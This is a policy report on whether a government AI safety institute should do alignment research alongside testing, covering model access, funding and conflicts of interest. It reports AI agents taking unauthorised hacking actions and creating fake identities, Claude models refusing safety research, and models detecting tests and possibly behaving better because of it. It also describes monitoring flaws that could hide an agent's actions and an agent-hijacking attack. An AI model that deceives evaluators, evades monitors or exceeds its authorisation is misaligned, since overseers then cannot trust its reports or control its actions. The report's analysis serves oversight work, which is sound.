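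Testers can also ask the model directly. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models records of 413 tests and 333 real conversations and coding sessions, and asked each model which were which. Given a random test and a random real record, the models rated the test as more test-like between 76% and 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Among the models with private weights, the newest from each company did best.

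These scores depend partly on the method. Questions that worked well for one company's models worked badly for another's, and the models' answers varied with which company's model had written the real records. Li and colleagues treat their results as an upper limit, because a model that can't spot a test when asked is unlikely to do so unprompted. They must also assume that the models answer honestly, which nobody has checked.

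The upper limit can be far too high. When staff asked Mythos 5 afterwards what its hacking exercise was for, it identified an alignment test 45% of the time. If it had behaved well in all of those cases, the 60% rate that testers saw would imply a true rate of 109%, which is impossible. Identifying a test when asked is evidently different from noticing it during the task and behaving better because of it, and only the latter affects the result.

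Another approach is to look inside the model. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple classifier trained on internal activations could tell test prompts from real ones in all six models studied. This shows that the models contain this information, but not that they act on it. In 2025, Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, then adjusted its activations so that it behaved during a test as it did with real users.

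A tester with that technique could estimate *r* by running each test twice, once normally and once with the adjustment. If the model misbehaved in 2% of normal runs and 10% of adjusted ones, *r* would be 1 − 2/10, or 80%. But the tester would need access to the model's internals, which developers rarely give outsiders. The tester would also need good evidence that the adjustment had affected only the model's awareness of the test, and getting that evidence requires research on how the model works.

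Some evidence also suggests the problem is smaller than it looks. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that models which say they are being tested behave much the same anyway, and Nayan and colleagues, who found that recognising a test and acting on that recognition vary independently. If these results hold for the newest models, the relevant *r* may be close to zero for many of them. Somebody would still have to show this for each new model, and a model that has learned not to say when it recognises a test would be the hardest to check.

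Testers who can't estimate *r* can decline to give a verdict. One outside evaluator has already refused to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the test. An institute could honestly do the same, but if models keep getting better at recognising tests, it could tell ministers less and less about whether the models are safe.

### Three rules for drawing the line

The sandbagging exercise suggests a hard case for any rule that separates evaluation from alignment research. Suppose an institute suspects that a new model is hiding a dangerous skill. Staff train a copy of the model on one correct answer, test it again and record a much higher score. Their work could count as either.

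One rule is to classify work by its purpose. The UK institute's Alignment Project does roughly this when it decides what to fund. UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* asks how to prevent AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions they attempt, and how to design systems that do not attempt them. The staff in the example only wanted an accurate score, so by this rule their work was evaluation.

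The same experiment can serve both evaluation and alignment research. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers use this kind of training to remove any sandbagging from their models. AISI lists its work on sandbagging under "developing mitigations", though the team responsible mainly studies risks. A director could therefore describe this research as either evaluation or alignment, depending on whether they wanted to expand or cut it.

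A stricter rule would forbid the institute to change the model. Anyone could check whether the institute had complied, but the rule gives the wrong answer here. The staff changed the model, so the rule would forbid a test that may be the only way to learn what the model can do. It would also forbid much of the ordinary training that evaluators use to bring out a model's abilities, which makes the model more capable but no better behaved. Meanwhile it would allow proofs about debate, which change no model. The rule could be limited to models that the public will use, but the institute releases no models, so the rule would then forbid nothing.

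Under the third rule, the institute may do whatever it needs to find and explain a fault, but the developer is responsible for fixing it. In the example, staff would report both scores and delete their copy, and the developer would decide whether to retrain the model and be responsible for the result. The institute's safeguards testers already work much like this when they report weaknesses to companies and test again after the repair.

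This rule also gives sensible answers in most of the other cases. The Mythos 5 investigation counts as evaluation because the investigators left the question about training to people who could study it. Research on evaluation awareness also counts as evaluation. The debate project counts as alignment research because it aims to produce a method for training honest models.

Of the three, responsibility for the fix is the most useful rule for a government to write into an institute's remit, but assigning someone to repair a model does not help if nobody knows how. The rule also allows far more research than most advocates of a narrow institute probably have in mind. Staff could train deliberately flawed models, study the internal workings of real ones and develop theories about why training goes wrong, as long as they did not design the fix.

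To keep its institute out of alignment research altogether, a government would have to stop it from testing for misaligned behaviour and limit it to testing capabilities and safeguards. Even then, the institute's capability scores would be reliable only for models that performed as well as they could on the tests.

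## Whether institutes get enough model access and computing power

How much an institute's staff can learn about a model depends on what the developer lets them see and change. Restricted access limits both testing and alignment research. In the sandbagging exercise, the tool that worked best was training the model a little further, which testers cannot do if they can only type in questions.

### What each level of access allows

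A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and its activations are the numbers it computes while processing an input. A checkpoint is a copy of the model that the developer saves partway through training. Fine-tuning doesn't always require access to the weights, because a developer can offer it as an online service.

The table runs roughly from the access that is easiest to get to the hardest.

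| Access | What it adds for testers | What it adds for alignment researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | Measure skills and behaviour with the public protections in place | Study how wording changes behaviour; stage debates between finished models |
| Queries with protections off | Measure the most a model can do, as in Zero Energy | Study the model's own tendencies without a filter hiding them |
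| Reasoning text | Learn why a model acted as it did, and whether it suspected a test | Find out whether monitoring the reasoning catches misbehaviour |
| Fine-tuning | Bring out hidden abilities | Train debaters; give a model a bad goal and try to remove it |
| Weights and activations | Look for internal signs of sandbagging or of recognising a test | Find what drives a behaviour inside the model and alter it |
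| Training checkpoints and data | Test a model before training ends | Trace when a fault appeared and which training produced it |
| Staff inside the developer | See what models do in the company's own use | Try a remedy on a model that is still in training |

Some alignment research needs little model access or computing power. An April 2026 paper from the AI Security Institute found that a model's sycophancy, its tendency to tell users what they want to hear, depends partly on how users phrase their messages. Anyone who can send messages to a model can run this kind of study, and proofs about debate don't require a model.

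Research on how training produces bad behaviour needs the most access. Without that access, the staff who investigated Mythos 5's attacks could not test their suspicion about the cause.

Testers increasingly need deep access too. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) argues that risks now emerge earlier, during development. Testing a model shortly before release makes sense for risks that begin when the public gets it, but it is too late to catch these earlier ones.

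### What the agreements promise

In June 2023 Sunak announced that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had pledged "early or priority access" to their models for research and safety. Engadget's *Google, OpenAI will share AI models with the UK government* noted that this might not mean complete access to the models and their code.

Later agreements are more specific, but companies can still leave them. The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025) promises the institute "priority technical access" to the company's frontier models, along with joint research on safety and security. It runs for 36 months and is not legally binding. Google DeepMind (2025) also promised to share proprietary models, data and ideas with the institute's researchers. AISI's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* lists monitoring models' reasoning text for alignment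 as one of the first joint subjects, so this agreement covers alignment research as well as testing.

OpenAI promised less in the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities*, under which cooperation "may include" a programme for sharing technical information and joint safety research. Silicon UK's *UK Government Partners Anthropic AI To Improve Public Services* reports that Anthropic agreed in February 2025 to continue its research with the institute on the capabilities and security risks of AI.

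Institutes have sometimes had deep access, but it varies by company and project. In *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security*, Whittaker describes government testers attacking safeguards in 2025 after Anthropic and OpenAI gave them deep access to their systems. The institute has also tested an unreleased snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5 and attacked the internal monitors that frontier companies use to watch their AI agents. But its staff could not read GPT-5's reasoning text when they audited that model for sabotage.

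The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models* reported that the American centre has had early access to OpenAI's models since 2024, when it was still the AI Safety Institute. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes what the centre did with early access to ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer on the user's behalf. After learning how the system was built, the centre's staff found two security flaws. They first thought the product's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker, but they then combined the flaws with an agent hijacking attack, and the combined attack succeeded about half the time. A successful attacker could have controlled the computer systems the agent was using and impersonated the user on websites where the user had logged in.

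That work helped make a product more secure, so OpenAI had an obvious interest in supporting it. A company has less reason to open its training data to a government researcher whose project may take three years and help its competitors.

### The White House request of September 2026

In June 2026 the United States temporarily restricted exports of two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which effectively barred foreign users from both. On 1 September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 only to approved partners. According to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, this was the first time Anthropic had left the UK institute out of pre-release testing. British officials told the Financial Times they feared a "wider protectionist shift" among American technology companies.

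De Zoete, the institute's director, wrote to Liam Byrne, chair of the House of Commons business committee, that Anthropic had given no organisation outside the US access to the model.

On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. Two days later Politico, citing a senior official and another person, both anonymous, reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies to keep new models from the British institute until American agencies had tested them. The official said the government wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models, and that this had been "our policy with every new frontier model", according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI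 models*. But the British institute had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release only weeks earlier. Either the American agencies had already finished testing that model or the policy was newer than the official suggested.

LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* cites a Telegraph report of 11 October that the White House reversed its position after lobbying by Narayan, the AI minister. The next day Narayan announced that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* quotes his speech, in which he credited talks at the United Nations and at a gathering of AI developers that the King hosted in Scotland.

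Cavanaugh and Camilleri's figure of 17 days for the interruption matches the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports, so the actual interruption may have been longer or shorter. Ministers have never confirmed that the institute lost access to anything beyond Mythos 5.1, according to The Indian Express. The reported reversal came 40 days after that model's launch. By 23 October the institute had published results for both Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5, and by December it had tested GPT-6.2 Astra with its safeguards off, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

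This episode suggests that unreliable access does more harm to an institute that only tests unreleased models than to one that also does research, although sceptics of government alignment research can cite it as proof that a foreign government's access is too fragile to support a long project. The request applied to new models, which matter most to testing. A test result that arrives after a launch is much less useful to ministers, whereas a study of debate is nearly as useful if it uses last year's model.

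The June restriction was more serious for research because it applied to models that companies were already selling. A British team halfway through a study of Mythos 5 might have had to stop. The memorandum with Google DeepMind offers little protection against this. DeepMind is based in London, but Google LLC of Mountain View, California, signed the memorandum, and Washington could make the same request of Google.

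### Outsiders inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with the same access as an employee, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. The arrangements in the table show how much access developers have been willing to give so far, and include a pilot that OpenAI ran before the pledges.

| Assessors and company | What they can see | Main limits |
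|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI, 21 July to 11 August | Internal code, documentation and some technical staff | One researcher each, always accompanied; only a broad public summary |
| METR at Anthropic, eight weeks | Records of what models did before, during and after several security incidents; staff may share confidential information | Both sides must agree to any extension |
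| Apollo Research at OpenAI, four months | Unreleased models, checkpoints, training data and flagged behaviour | OpenAI chooses which staff they may talk to |
| METR at OpenAI | Checkpoints and monitoring records from the company's largest reinforcement learning run | Covers that one run |
| Transluce at OpenAI, six weeks | OpenAI's alignment tests, their results and some unreleased models | May not publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
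| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

(Reinforcement learning is training in which a model tries tasks and receives rewards for good results.)

These outsiders can study things that the UK institute's Mythos 5 investigators could not. Apollo, for example, will examine whether OpenAI's training gave its models an incentive to work secretly against their developers. The British staff had to leave a similar question open about Anthropic's training. Goodfire's findings go to people who can change how OpenAI trains its models, so its work is closer to alignment research than to inspection.

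Within three weeks, the pilot's two researchers found several weaknesses in OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents, including one that could have let an agent keep hundreds of its actions from being monitored, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI said it had patched the weaknesses that affected the protections in use, but the researchers had not checked the patches.

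Critics object that none of this gives outsiders the access an employee has. The assessors OpenAI chose in November cannot read the company's internal messages, and Apollo must involve OpenAI before talking substantively with any employee OpenAI has not pre-approved. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that employees "help you find your blind spots". OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. METR had proposed a standard a month earlier, that outside researchers should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Mowshowitz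 adds that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices.

Most private projects with the deepest access to models last only weeks or months. That is long enough to find a fault in a monitoring system but probably not to develop a new way of training models. This weakens the argument that institutes can stick to testing because private groups now do the work that needs the deepest access.

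It is also unclear whether a company would give a foreign government the same terms. Reuters has reported that AI companies worry about assessors taking secrets to rivals. Civil servants may be less likely than private researchers to join a rival, but the White House might object to British officials seeing the training data of an American model. The American centre would not face that objection, but alignment research is not among its tasks.

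### What open-weight models can replace

An institute can avoid much of this dependence by studying open-weight models. Its staff can read the models' reasoning text, fine-tune them, examine their activations and remove their protections without asking anyone. The staff usually cannot see the training data or intermediate checkpoints, because most companies that publish weights keep those private.

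Open-weight models are also less capable than the best closed ones. AISI found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months before them. Through most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months. The gap may differ for other abilities.

That gap is small compared with the length of a research project. Suppose a team begins a year-long project with an open model that matches a six-month-old closed one. When the team publishes, its results will be about a model 18 months behind the frontier. A team that started with a brand-new closed model would still finish a year behind.

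Whether institutes need the most capable models depends on the research question. Researchers can use an open model to find out whether debate training settles into a stable state, whether a dishonest debater can win with obfuscated arguments, and whether auditors can detect a bad goal that a red team has trained into a model. If a method fails on a weaker model, developers have a reason to distrust it on a stronger one. If it succeeds, someone still has to show that it works on a model capable enough to look for ways around it.

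Researchers cannot learn why a particular closed model misbehaves by studying open models. Mythos 5 and its successor Mythos 5.1 behaved very differently in the institute's scenarios, and the cause may lie in how Anthropic trained them. A researcher could train an open model to reason in the same convenient way, but this would show only one way to produce the fault, which may not be how it arose at Anthropic.

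An institute can still do a lot within these limits. Most of the alignment team's published questions about debate concern a general method, and researchers can make progress on them with models that anyone can download.

### Computing power

Running a finished model is fairly cheap. GPT-6 Astra's median Zero Energy run cost $429 and GPT-6.2 Astra's cost $168, according to Help Net Security. At those prices, the 23 completed runs cost very roughly $7,000 in total. The staff time spent building the test almost certainly cost far more.

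Searching for rare misbehaviour costs more because testers need many runs. If a model doesn't misbehave in 300 runs, its misbehaviour rate is probably below about 1%. At $168 each, those runs would cost about $50,000. Lowering that limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 runs and cost about $500,000. The UK institute could afford this for a few models a year, but the American centre, with about $15 million a year, would find it hard.

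The computing power needed for training varies far more. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about 6 × *N* × *D* arithmetic operations, where *N* is the number of weights and *D* is the number of tokens in the training data. Fine-tuning a model with 70 billion weights on 100 million tokens would then take about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations. An AI chip that performs 3 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would finish in about 39 hours. Training the same model from scratch on 15 trillion tokens would take 150,000 times as many operations, or about seven weeks on 5,000 such chips.

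Much useful alignment research is at the low end of this range. The sandbagging exercise, which trained models on a single answer, was probably limited more by people's time than by computing power.

A public body would struggle to afford training agents by reinforcement learning. Suppose researchers trained an agent over 100,000 attempts to stay within its authorised limits during long hacking tasks. If each attempt cost as much as a Zero Energy run, the total would be about $17 million, more than the American centre's annual budget. With shorter tasks and a smaller model, at $1 an attempt, it would be $100,000. An institute could therefore test a training method on a small scale but would probably need a developer to show that it works on the largest models.

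Britain has some public computing power that its institute can use. In the institute's founding paper, DSIT described the planned Isambard-AI as "one of Europe's most powerful supercomputers purpose-built for AI". Scientists in other fields also use the machine, so an institute could not count on having all of it. The institute can also pass computing credits on to the researchers it funds.

More public computing power would help institutes experiment on open-weight models but would not increase their access to closed ones. The British government's extra £120 million could pay for many fine-tuning experiments, but it would not entitle the institute's staff to see how Anthropic trained Mythos 5.

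### When AI agents do the research

Developers now hand much of their own research to AI agents. If agents can do alignment research well, an institute might need fewer of the specialists it struggles to hire at government salaries. A team of 20 could then run experiments that once needed 100 people.

But developers can use the same agents, and they have more computing power. Suppose a developer has 50 times as many researchers as an institute and 1,000 times as much computing power. While people do most of the research, the developer's advantage is roughly 50 to one. If agents do nearly all of it, the advantage moves towards 1,000 to one, because whoever can run more agents gets more research done. The institute would learn more than it does today but still fall further behind. This matters less if developers neglect the questions the institute studies, since the institute needs only enough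 computing power to answer those.

AI agents are not yet reliable enough to do an institute's research without human checking. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026, three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI investigating. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as having "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand. An institute would still need people who could spot such mistakes, and those people would have to check far more work than before.

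Alignment research also has a difficulty of its own, because the agents might be the models under suspicion. In the UK institute's audit, two Claude models often refused to help with safety research. A subtly flawed experiment might not be as easy to notice as a refusal.

A British institute that used American agents to do its research would depend on American companies and officials for those agents as well as for the models it studies. The June 2026 restrictions would have cut off its access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5 overnight. It could instead run open-weight agents on publicly owned computers, though they would probably be several months behind.

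## Whether research weakens a neutral tester

Outsiders may trust an institute's test results less the more closely its staff work with developers on new safety methods, even if the institute has all the access it wants.

### How a conflict would arise

A bad result for a model trained with an institute's own method would embarrass the institute. The problem gets worse when developers use different methods. Suppose the UK institute spends four years turning debate into a usable training method, and one developer adopts it while a rival uses its own. When the institute tests both companies' new models for deception, its staff may be slow to accept evidence that the rival's method is better.

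This could distort the results without anyone falsifying anything, because testers choose the scenarios, the wording and the number of runs, and these choices greatly affect them. For example, adding one sentence about what was out of scope prevented most of GPT-6 Astra's attempted attacks.

Repeating a test can mislead too. If a model misbehaves in 2% of runs, testers who run it 50 times have a 36% chance of seeing nothing wrong. If they blame any misbehaviour on a faulty set-up and start again, up to three attempts in total, their chance of getting a clean set of 50 runs rises to about 74%. They could then publish that set, honestly believing they had repaired a faulty test.

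Joint work adds to the pressure, since a researcher halfway through a study with Anthropic or Google DeepMind needs the company to keep cooperating. Developers also help fund the Alignment Project, the institute's grant programme.

The institute could lose trust even if its staff were completely fair, because a good result for a model trained with the institute's own method would look suspicious.

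### Whether it has happened

There appears to be no known case of an institute softening a finding to protect a method or a research partner. Some of the UK institute's harshest published findings concern companies it does research with. In August 2026 it reported 19 unauthorised actions by AI agents in 10 of 122 test runs. Anthropic's agent took 17 of the actions and OpenAI's took two, according to The Insider's *Исследователи уличили ИИ-агентов Anthropic и OpenAI в создании фальшивых личностей*, which cites Reuters.

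The institute did not say which agent had created the fake identities, and Anthropic confirmed that the agent was its own. The omission is weak evidence of favouritism, because the institute had already given the count for each company, and in October it published a full investigation with Mythos 5 in the title.

The lack of a known case is only moderately reassuring. The institute keeps some results private, and its staff sign strict non-disclosure agreements, as Mint reported, so outsiders would rarely learn if someone had toned down a draft.

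Safeguards testing comes closest to a conflict of interest in practice. When the UK institute reported that developers' protections had become much harder to break, it was judging protections it had helped to improve, though it also reported that it could still get round all of them. People who want a narrow institute generally approve of this cycle of testing, repair and retesting, so a ban on alignment research would leave it in place.

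### What a tester faces anyway

Much of the pressure comes from the need for access, and an institute that only tests new models depends on access more than one that also works on theory. In 2024, when most of the UK institute's published work was testing, the Ada Lovelace Institute noted reports that three of the four major developers had not given the UK institute the early access it had requested. Hersey (2025), in *AI giants are shying from safety pledges and pushing voluntary model testing*, also complained about testing, describing OpenAI and Anthropic as building "cosier relationships with testing bodies". He saw this as part of an attempt to keep strict British and American rules at bay.

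Mint's columnist took the opposite view, that a state-backed tester in London has no commercial conflicts of interest. A state-backed researcher has none either, since the institute earns nothing when a developer adopts its ideas.

Alignment research gives staff a personal and professional stake in one way of training models. Testers have a similar stake in the tests they invent, and may not like to admit that a model has detected them. But a bad test can mislead people about any company's model, whereas attachment to a training method favours the companies that use it. For now this danger is mostly hypothetical, because the institute's work on debate is still far from a method that a developer could use.

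### Pay, recruitment and movement of staff

The institute competes for staff with the companies it tests. Specialists in this field expect to start work about a week after applying, according to the Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026). The Commission, which regulates hiring in the British civil service, therefore let the institute appoint a small number of people without open competition. The jobs had to fit agreed types, and candidates had to pass several technical and behavioural interviews. The Commission later raised the limit on the number of appointments and extended the approach to other bodies.

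The Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2* (2025) lists 15 appointments to the institute at senior pay. They include the head of testing and the head of alignment, whose appointments the department reported five days apart. All 15 were temporary appointments of 24 months and none was a secondment, so the list gives no evidence that developers were lending the institute senior staff.

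Short appointments may affect an institute's neutrality more than alignment research does. Someone a year into a two-year post has to think about the next job, and AI companies are among the most likely employers. This applies to the head of testing as much as to the head of alignment.

In spring 2026 the institute offered £65,000 to £145,000 to researchers joining its Alignment Red Team, which looks for misaligned behaviour in new models. The top figure combined a base salary of £68,770 with a technical allowance of £76,230, according to the AI Security Institute's *(Alignment) Research Engineer/Research Scientist*. A senior researcher could earn more than the deputy director in charge of recruitment, whose post paid at most £117,800. The AI Safety Institute's *Deputy Director, Talent & Operations*, the advertisement for that post, puts total staff at about 250, so the figure of roughly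 100 in The New York Times probably covered only technical staff.

The institute does not appear to publish how many people leave or where they go. Its parent department at the time, DSIT (2026), recorded two officials who moved to Anthropic in 2025, but did not identify either as institute staff. One, a deputy director for international AI policy, had to avoid contact with the government for three months and accept limits on lobbying for a year, though she could still work on Anthropic's agreement with the government. The other, a head of AI engineering, started at Anthropic the day after leaving. DSIT's main condition was that he not use privileged information.

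The Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Сотрудники ИИ-компаний жалуются на стресс из-за психологического давления* cites a September 2026 Financial Times report that several institute staff had taken sick leave because of stress. The report's sources blamed both tight schedules for testing unreleased models and worries about how quickly the technology was advancing. A sceptic could reasonably argue that the institute should relieve its testers before hiring more theorists. But more testers might not help much if developers give the institute only a short time with each model.

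It is hard to establish whether research posts attract people who would not take a job that only involved testing. The institute evidently expects them to, since it offered Alignment Red Team applicants "freedom to pursue research bets without product pressure" and opportunities to publish. Members of that team also test models before release, so in this case the research may bring in testers.

Geoffrey Irving's experience supports this argument less well. He recalls in *Reflections on AISI* that he left Google DeepMind expecting to give up technical safety research and advise on policy. The prospect of doing alignment research therefore did not draw the institute's best-known alignment researcher. He is now leaving, for family reasons, to start an alignment non-profit in California, though he will continue to advise the institute.

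The effect on testing also depends on whom the institute hires. A complexity theorist who works on proofs about debate would probably never have taken a job building simulated computer networks for tests. A good software engineer could build those networks or run alignment experiments, so a year the engineer spends on alignment takes a year of work away from testing.

### What developers already cover

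Irving has worked on both sides, so his opinion on duplication is useful. He used to think that most useful safety research belonged inside the companies, because they have the models and the computing power. He now calls that "a bad take". He argues that company safety teams drift towards research that only they can do, such as experiments on full-scale reinforcement learning, and that groupthink and shared preferences narrow their choices further. But Irving is about to run an independent research group, so he has an interest in the conclusion, and one person's judgement can't replace a survey of what the companies do.

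The overlap varies by topic.

| Topic | What developers do | What the UK institute does |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards against misuse | Build and run the protections | Attacks them and reports the weaknesses |
| Control | Had nothing in place when the institute started, according to Irving; OpenAI and Anthropic now use monitors | First tested simulated defences, and has since attacked real monitors |
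| Tests for misaligned behaviour | Run their own tests and publish some of the tools | Found that Claude models sometimes refused to help with safety research, which Anthropic then fixed |
| Debate | OpenAI researchers, including Irving, proposed it in 2018 | Studies what a proof of honesty would need |

The institute's safeguards work overlaps heavily with the companies' own, but its staff do not work for the company whose product they are attacking. It appears to have started work on control before developers were using the methods. That supports public research, but it also means the institute should keep checking whether a neglected topic is still neglected. Its work on the theory of debate probably duplicates company research the least and is the furthest from producing anything a company could use.

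### Rules that could protect the tester

The simplest protection would be to bar anyone who has worked on a training method from testing models that use it. The UK institute's alignment team is already separate from its Alignment Red Team. But according to a 2026 AISI job notice, the institute's director leads it jointly with a chief research officer, so the rule would also have to cover the managers who approve test reports. An institute with a dozen staff could hardly divide its work this way.

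Published conflict rules also help, and the UK institute has had some since its early days. In June 2023, Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, became chair of the institute's predecessor. DSIT's *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests* (2025) records that he sold his shares in Anthropic and several other AI companies at their June 2023 value, so he gained nothing from later increases. He also agreed to stay out of purchasing decisions involving companies he had a financial interest in, and not to share confidential information.

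Those rules deal with money and secrets. A scientist can't sell off an attachment to a theory the way they could sell shares, so an institute would need to declare that kind of interest in its test reports, for example by stating that "our staff helped to develop the method used to train this model". Staff on loan to EPSRC, a British research funder, must already declare their interests every year, and the minutes of meetings must record any conflict and what was done about it, according to UKRI's *Managing conflicts of interest of EPSRC-seconded staff*. Apollo Research, one of OpenAI's outside assessors, described its own policy in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025).

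Testers could also fix the scenarios and the number of runs in advance, and report every run. This would prevent the problem of repeated attempts, whatever the reason for them. If a test involves secrets, they could file the plan with another agency.

Outside review would be the strongest check short of splitting the institute. If a developer used a method the institute had helped invent, a second tester could repeat the evaluation. The British and American institutes have tested models together before. But the second tester would also need access to the model, and secret tests on weapons would be difficult to share.

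### A separate laboratory

A government could instead move alignment research to another organisation, much as the United States split its Atomic Energy Commission in 1974. The testers would then have no training method to defend. But the researchers would lose daily contact with people who see new models misbehave. The Mythos 5 investigation began with an accident during a test, and a separate laboratory might have learned about the accident only from the published report.

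The best-known British proposal would have done the reverse. In *A New National Purpose* (2023), former Labour prime minister Tony Blair and former Conservative leader William Hague proposed a national AI laboratory called Sentinel, five months before the UK institute existed. They wanted to wind down the Alan Turing Institute and fund Sentinel instead, Times Higher Education reported.

A post by the Tony Blair Institute, *Tony Blair Institute AI safety work*, reproduces Blair and Hague's plan for Sentinel. Sentinel would test companies' models. It would also design new kinds of AI that were easier to interpret and control, because companies were concentrating on language models. The law might require companies to hand over their models' code. Blair and Hague cited DeepMind's former budget of about £1 billion a year as a reference point, roughly 15 times what the UK institute spends now.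 They wanted Sentinel to become the "brain" of an international regulator within five years.

The UK institute lacks the money and legal powers for most of this. But Sentinel would not have solved the problem of neutrality, because it was meant to combine research with regulation. Blair and Hague argued that nobody yet understood AI well enough to regulate it without constant research. Their laboratory would have invented its own safer algorithms while advising a regulator on everybody else's. They also suggested giving cooperative companies public data for training as a reward, which would have created another tie to the industry.

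They compared Sentinel loosely to CERN, the European physics laboratory that its member states fund jointly. Others have called for a "CERN for AI" but mean different things by it. In the most ambitious version, several governments would pool enough money to train large models of their own. Researchers could then study the training data and every checkpoint without a company's permission, which no safety institute can do with the leading closed models. But the laboratory would then be a frontier developer itself, and someone else would have to test its models.

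## Funding outside researchers instead of doing the work in house

A government can pay for alignment research without employing the researchers. The UK institute does this mainly through the Alignment Project. Its grantees work in their own universities, non-profits and companies, and they include people the institute could probably never have hired.

### How the Alignment Project works

The British government launched the project on 30 July 2025 with just over £15 million. The institute had nine initial partners, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Two were Canadian (the country's AI safety institute and CIFAR) and two were British public funders (ARIA and UKRI, the body that oversees the research councils). The others were Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Schmidt Sciences, Halcyon Futures and the Safe AI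 Fund. Amazon offered up to £5 million in cloud computing credits.

Researchers at universities, non-profits and companies in any country could apply. The first form asked for at most 1,200 words on the problem, the expected results and the budget. Applications closed on 10 September, and the UK AI Security Institute planned to tell applicants a week later whether they had made the shortlist. According to the institute's *How to apply*, its researchers, acting as "Research Sponsors", judged whether the work was relevant, feasible, original and likely to produce something others could use, and whether the team seemed able to deliver it.

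Each shortlisted team then had about four weeks to improve its plan and budget with the help of a sponsor. The sponsor could not sit on the panel that assessed the final version, because the institute wanted to avoid "advocacy bias". A Selection Board made the funding decisions after hearing from the panel. The other funders could also score applications by their own criteria and set their own terms, so the British board may not have controlled all the funding.

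Most Alignment Project grants are between £50,000 and £1 million, and the recommended length is six to 24 months. Grantees can also get computing credits and advice from a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute. A company may instead receive venture capital from a private funder in return for a share of the company. According to the institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), the project normally pays grantees monthly in arrears, after they report on agreed milestones. Grantees usually have a monthly call with their sponsor and must write a final report.

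Grantees own what they invent, but the project gets a free worldwide licence to use it and may pass that licence on. This partly answers the worry that a company that pays for a safety method will keep it from its rivals. If a grantee found a better way to train honest models, the project could in principle let every developer use it.

### The first round

The UK AI Security Institute received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. It shortlisted 101 of them (about one in eight) and in February 2026 announced 60 grants (about 7.5% of applications), according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The winners came from eight countries.

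By then the fund had grown to £27 million. OpenAI, Microsoft, Australia's institute and three private funders had joined, and £12 million of new money had come in. Official accounts describe the £27 million differently. In February, DSIT's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* called it the sum "now available" and said there would be a second round that summer, suggesting that some of it might be for later grants. By August, the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* stated that the first round had awarded over £27 million to over 60 projects.

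The later version is probably right. OpenAI had already said that its contribution would fund more projects in the round then under way, and the institute had no second round to save money for. The awarded money has not necessarily all been spent, since the project pays in arrears and some grants may run into 2028.

If £27 million covers 60 projects, the average grant is £450,000, or about £367,000 plus computing if the total includes all £5 million of Amazon's credits. Individual grants vary a lot. Amii's two projects each get $165,000 a year, roughly £90,000 if that figure is in Canadian dollars, with an option to extend for only one more year. Some other projects must therefore be getting more than the average.

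### What the money pays for

One grant went to LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, for a system called Scientist AI. One part proposes hypotheses and another checks them. They communicate in ordinary language, which should make their reasoning easier for people to inspect. LawZero trains the checker to have as little agency as possible, so it should pursue no aims of its own and have less reason to deceive. The system also tracks the source and reliability of its web data, which should help it separate fact from opinion.

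Bengio also sits on the Alignment Project's advisory board. Under the published rules, advisers have no part in choosing grants, and assessors must consider conflicts of interest from the first stage. The institute did not explain in its announcement how it dealt with Bengio's conflict of interest.

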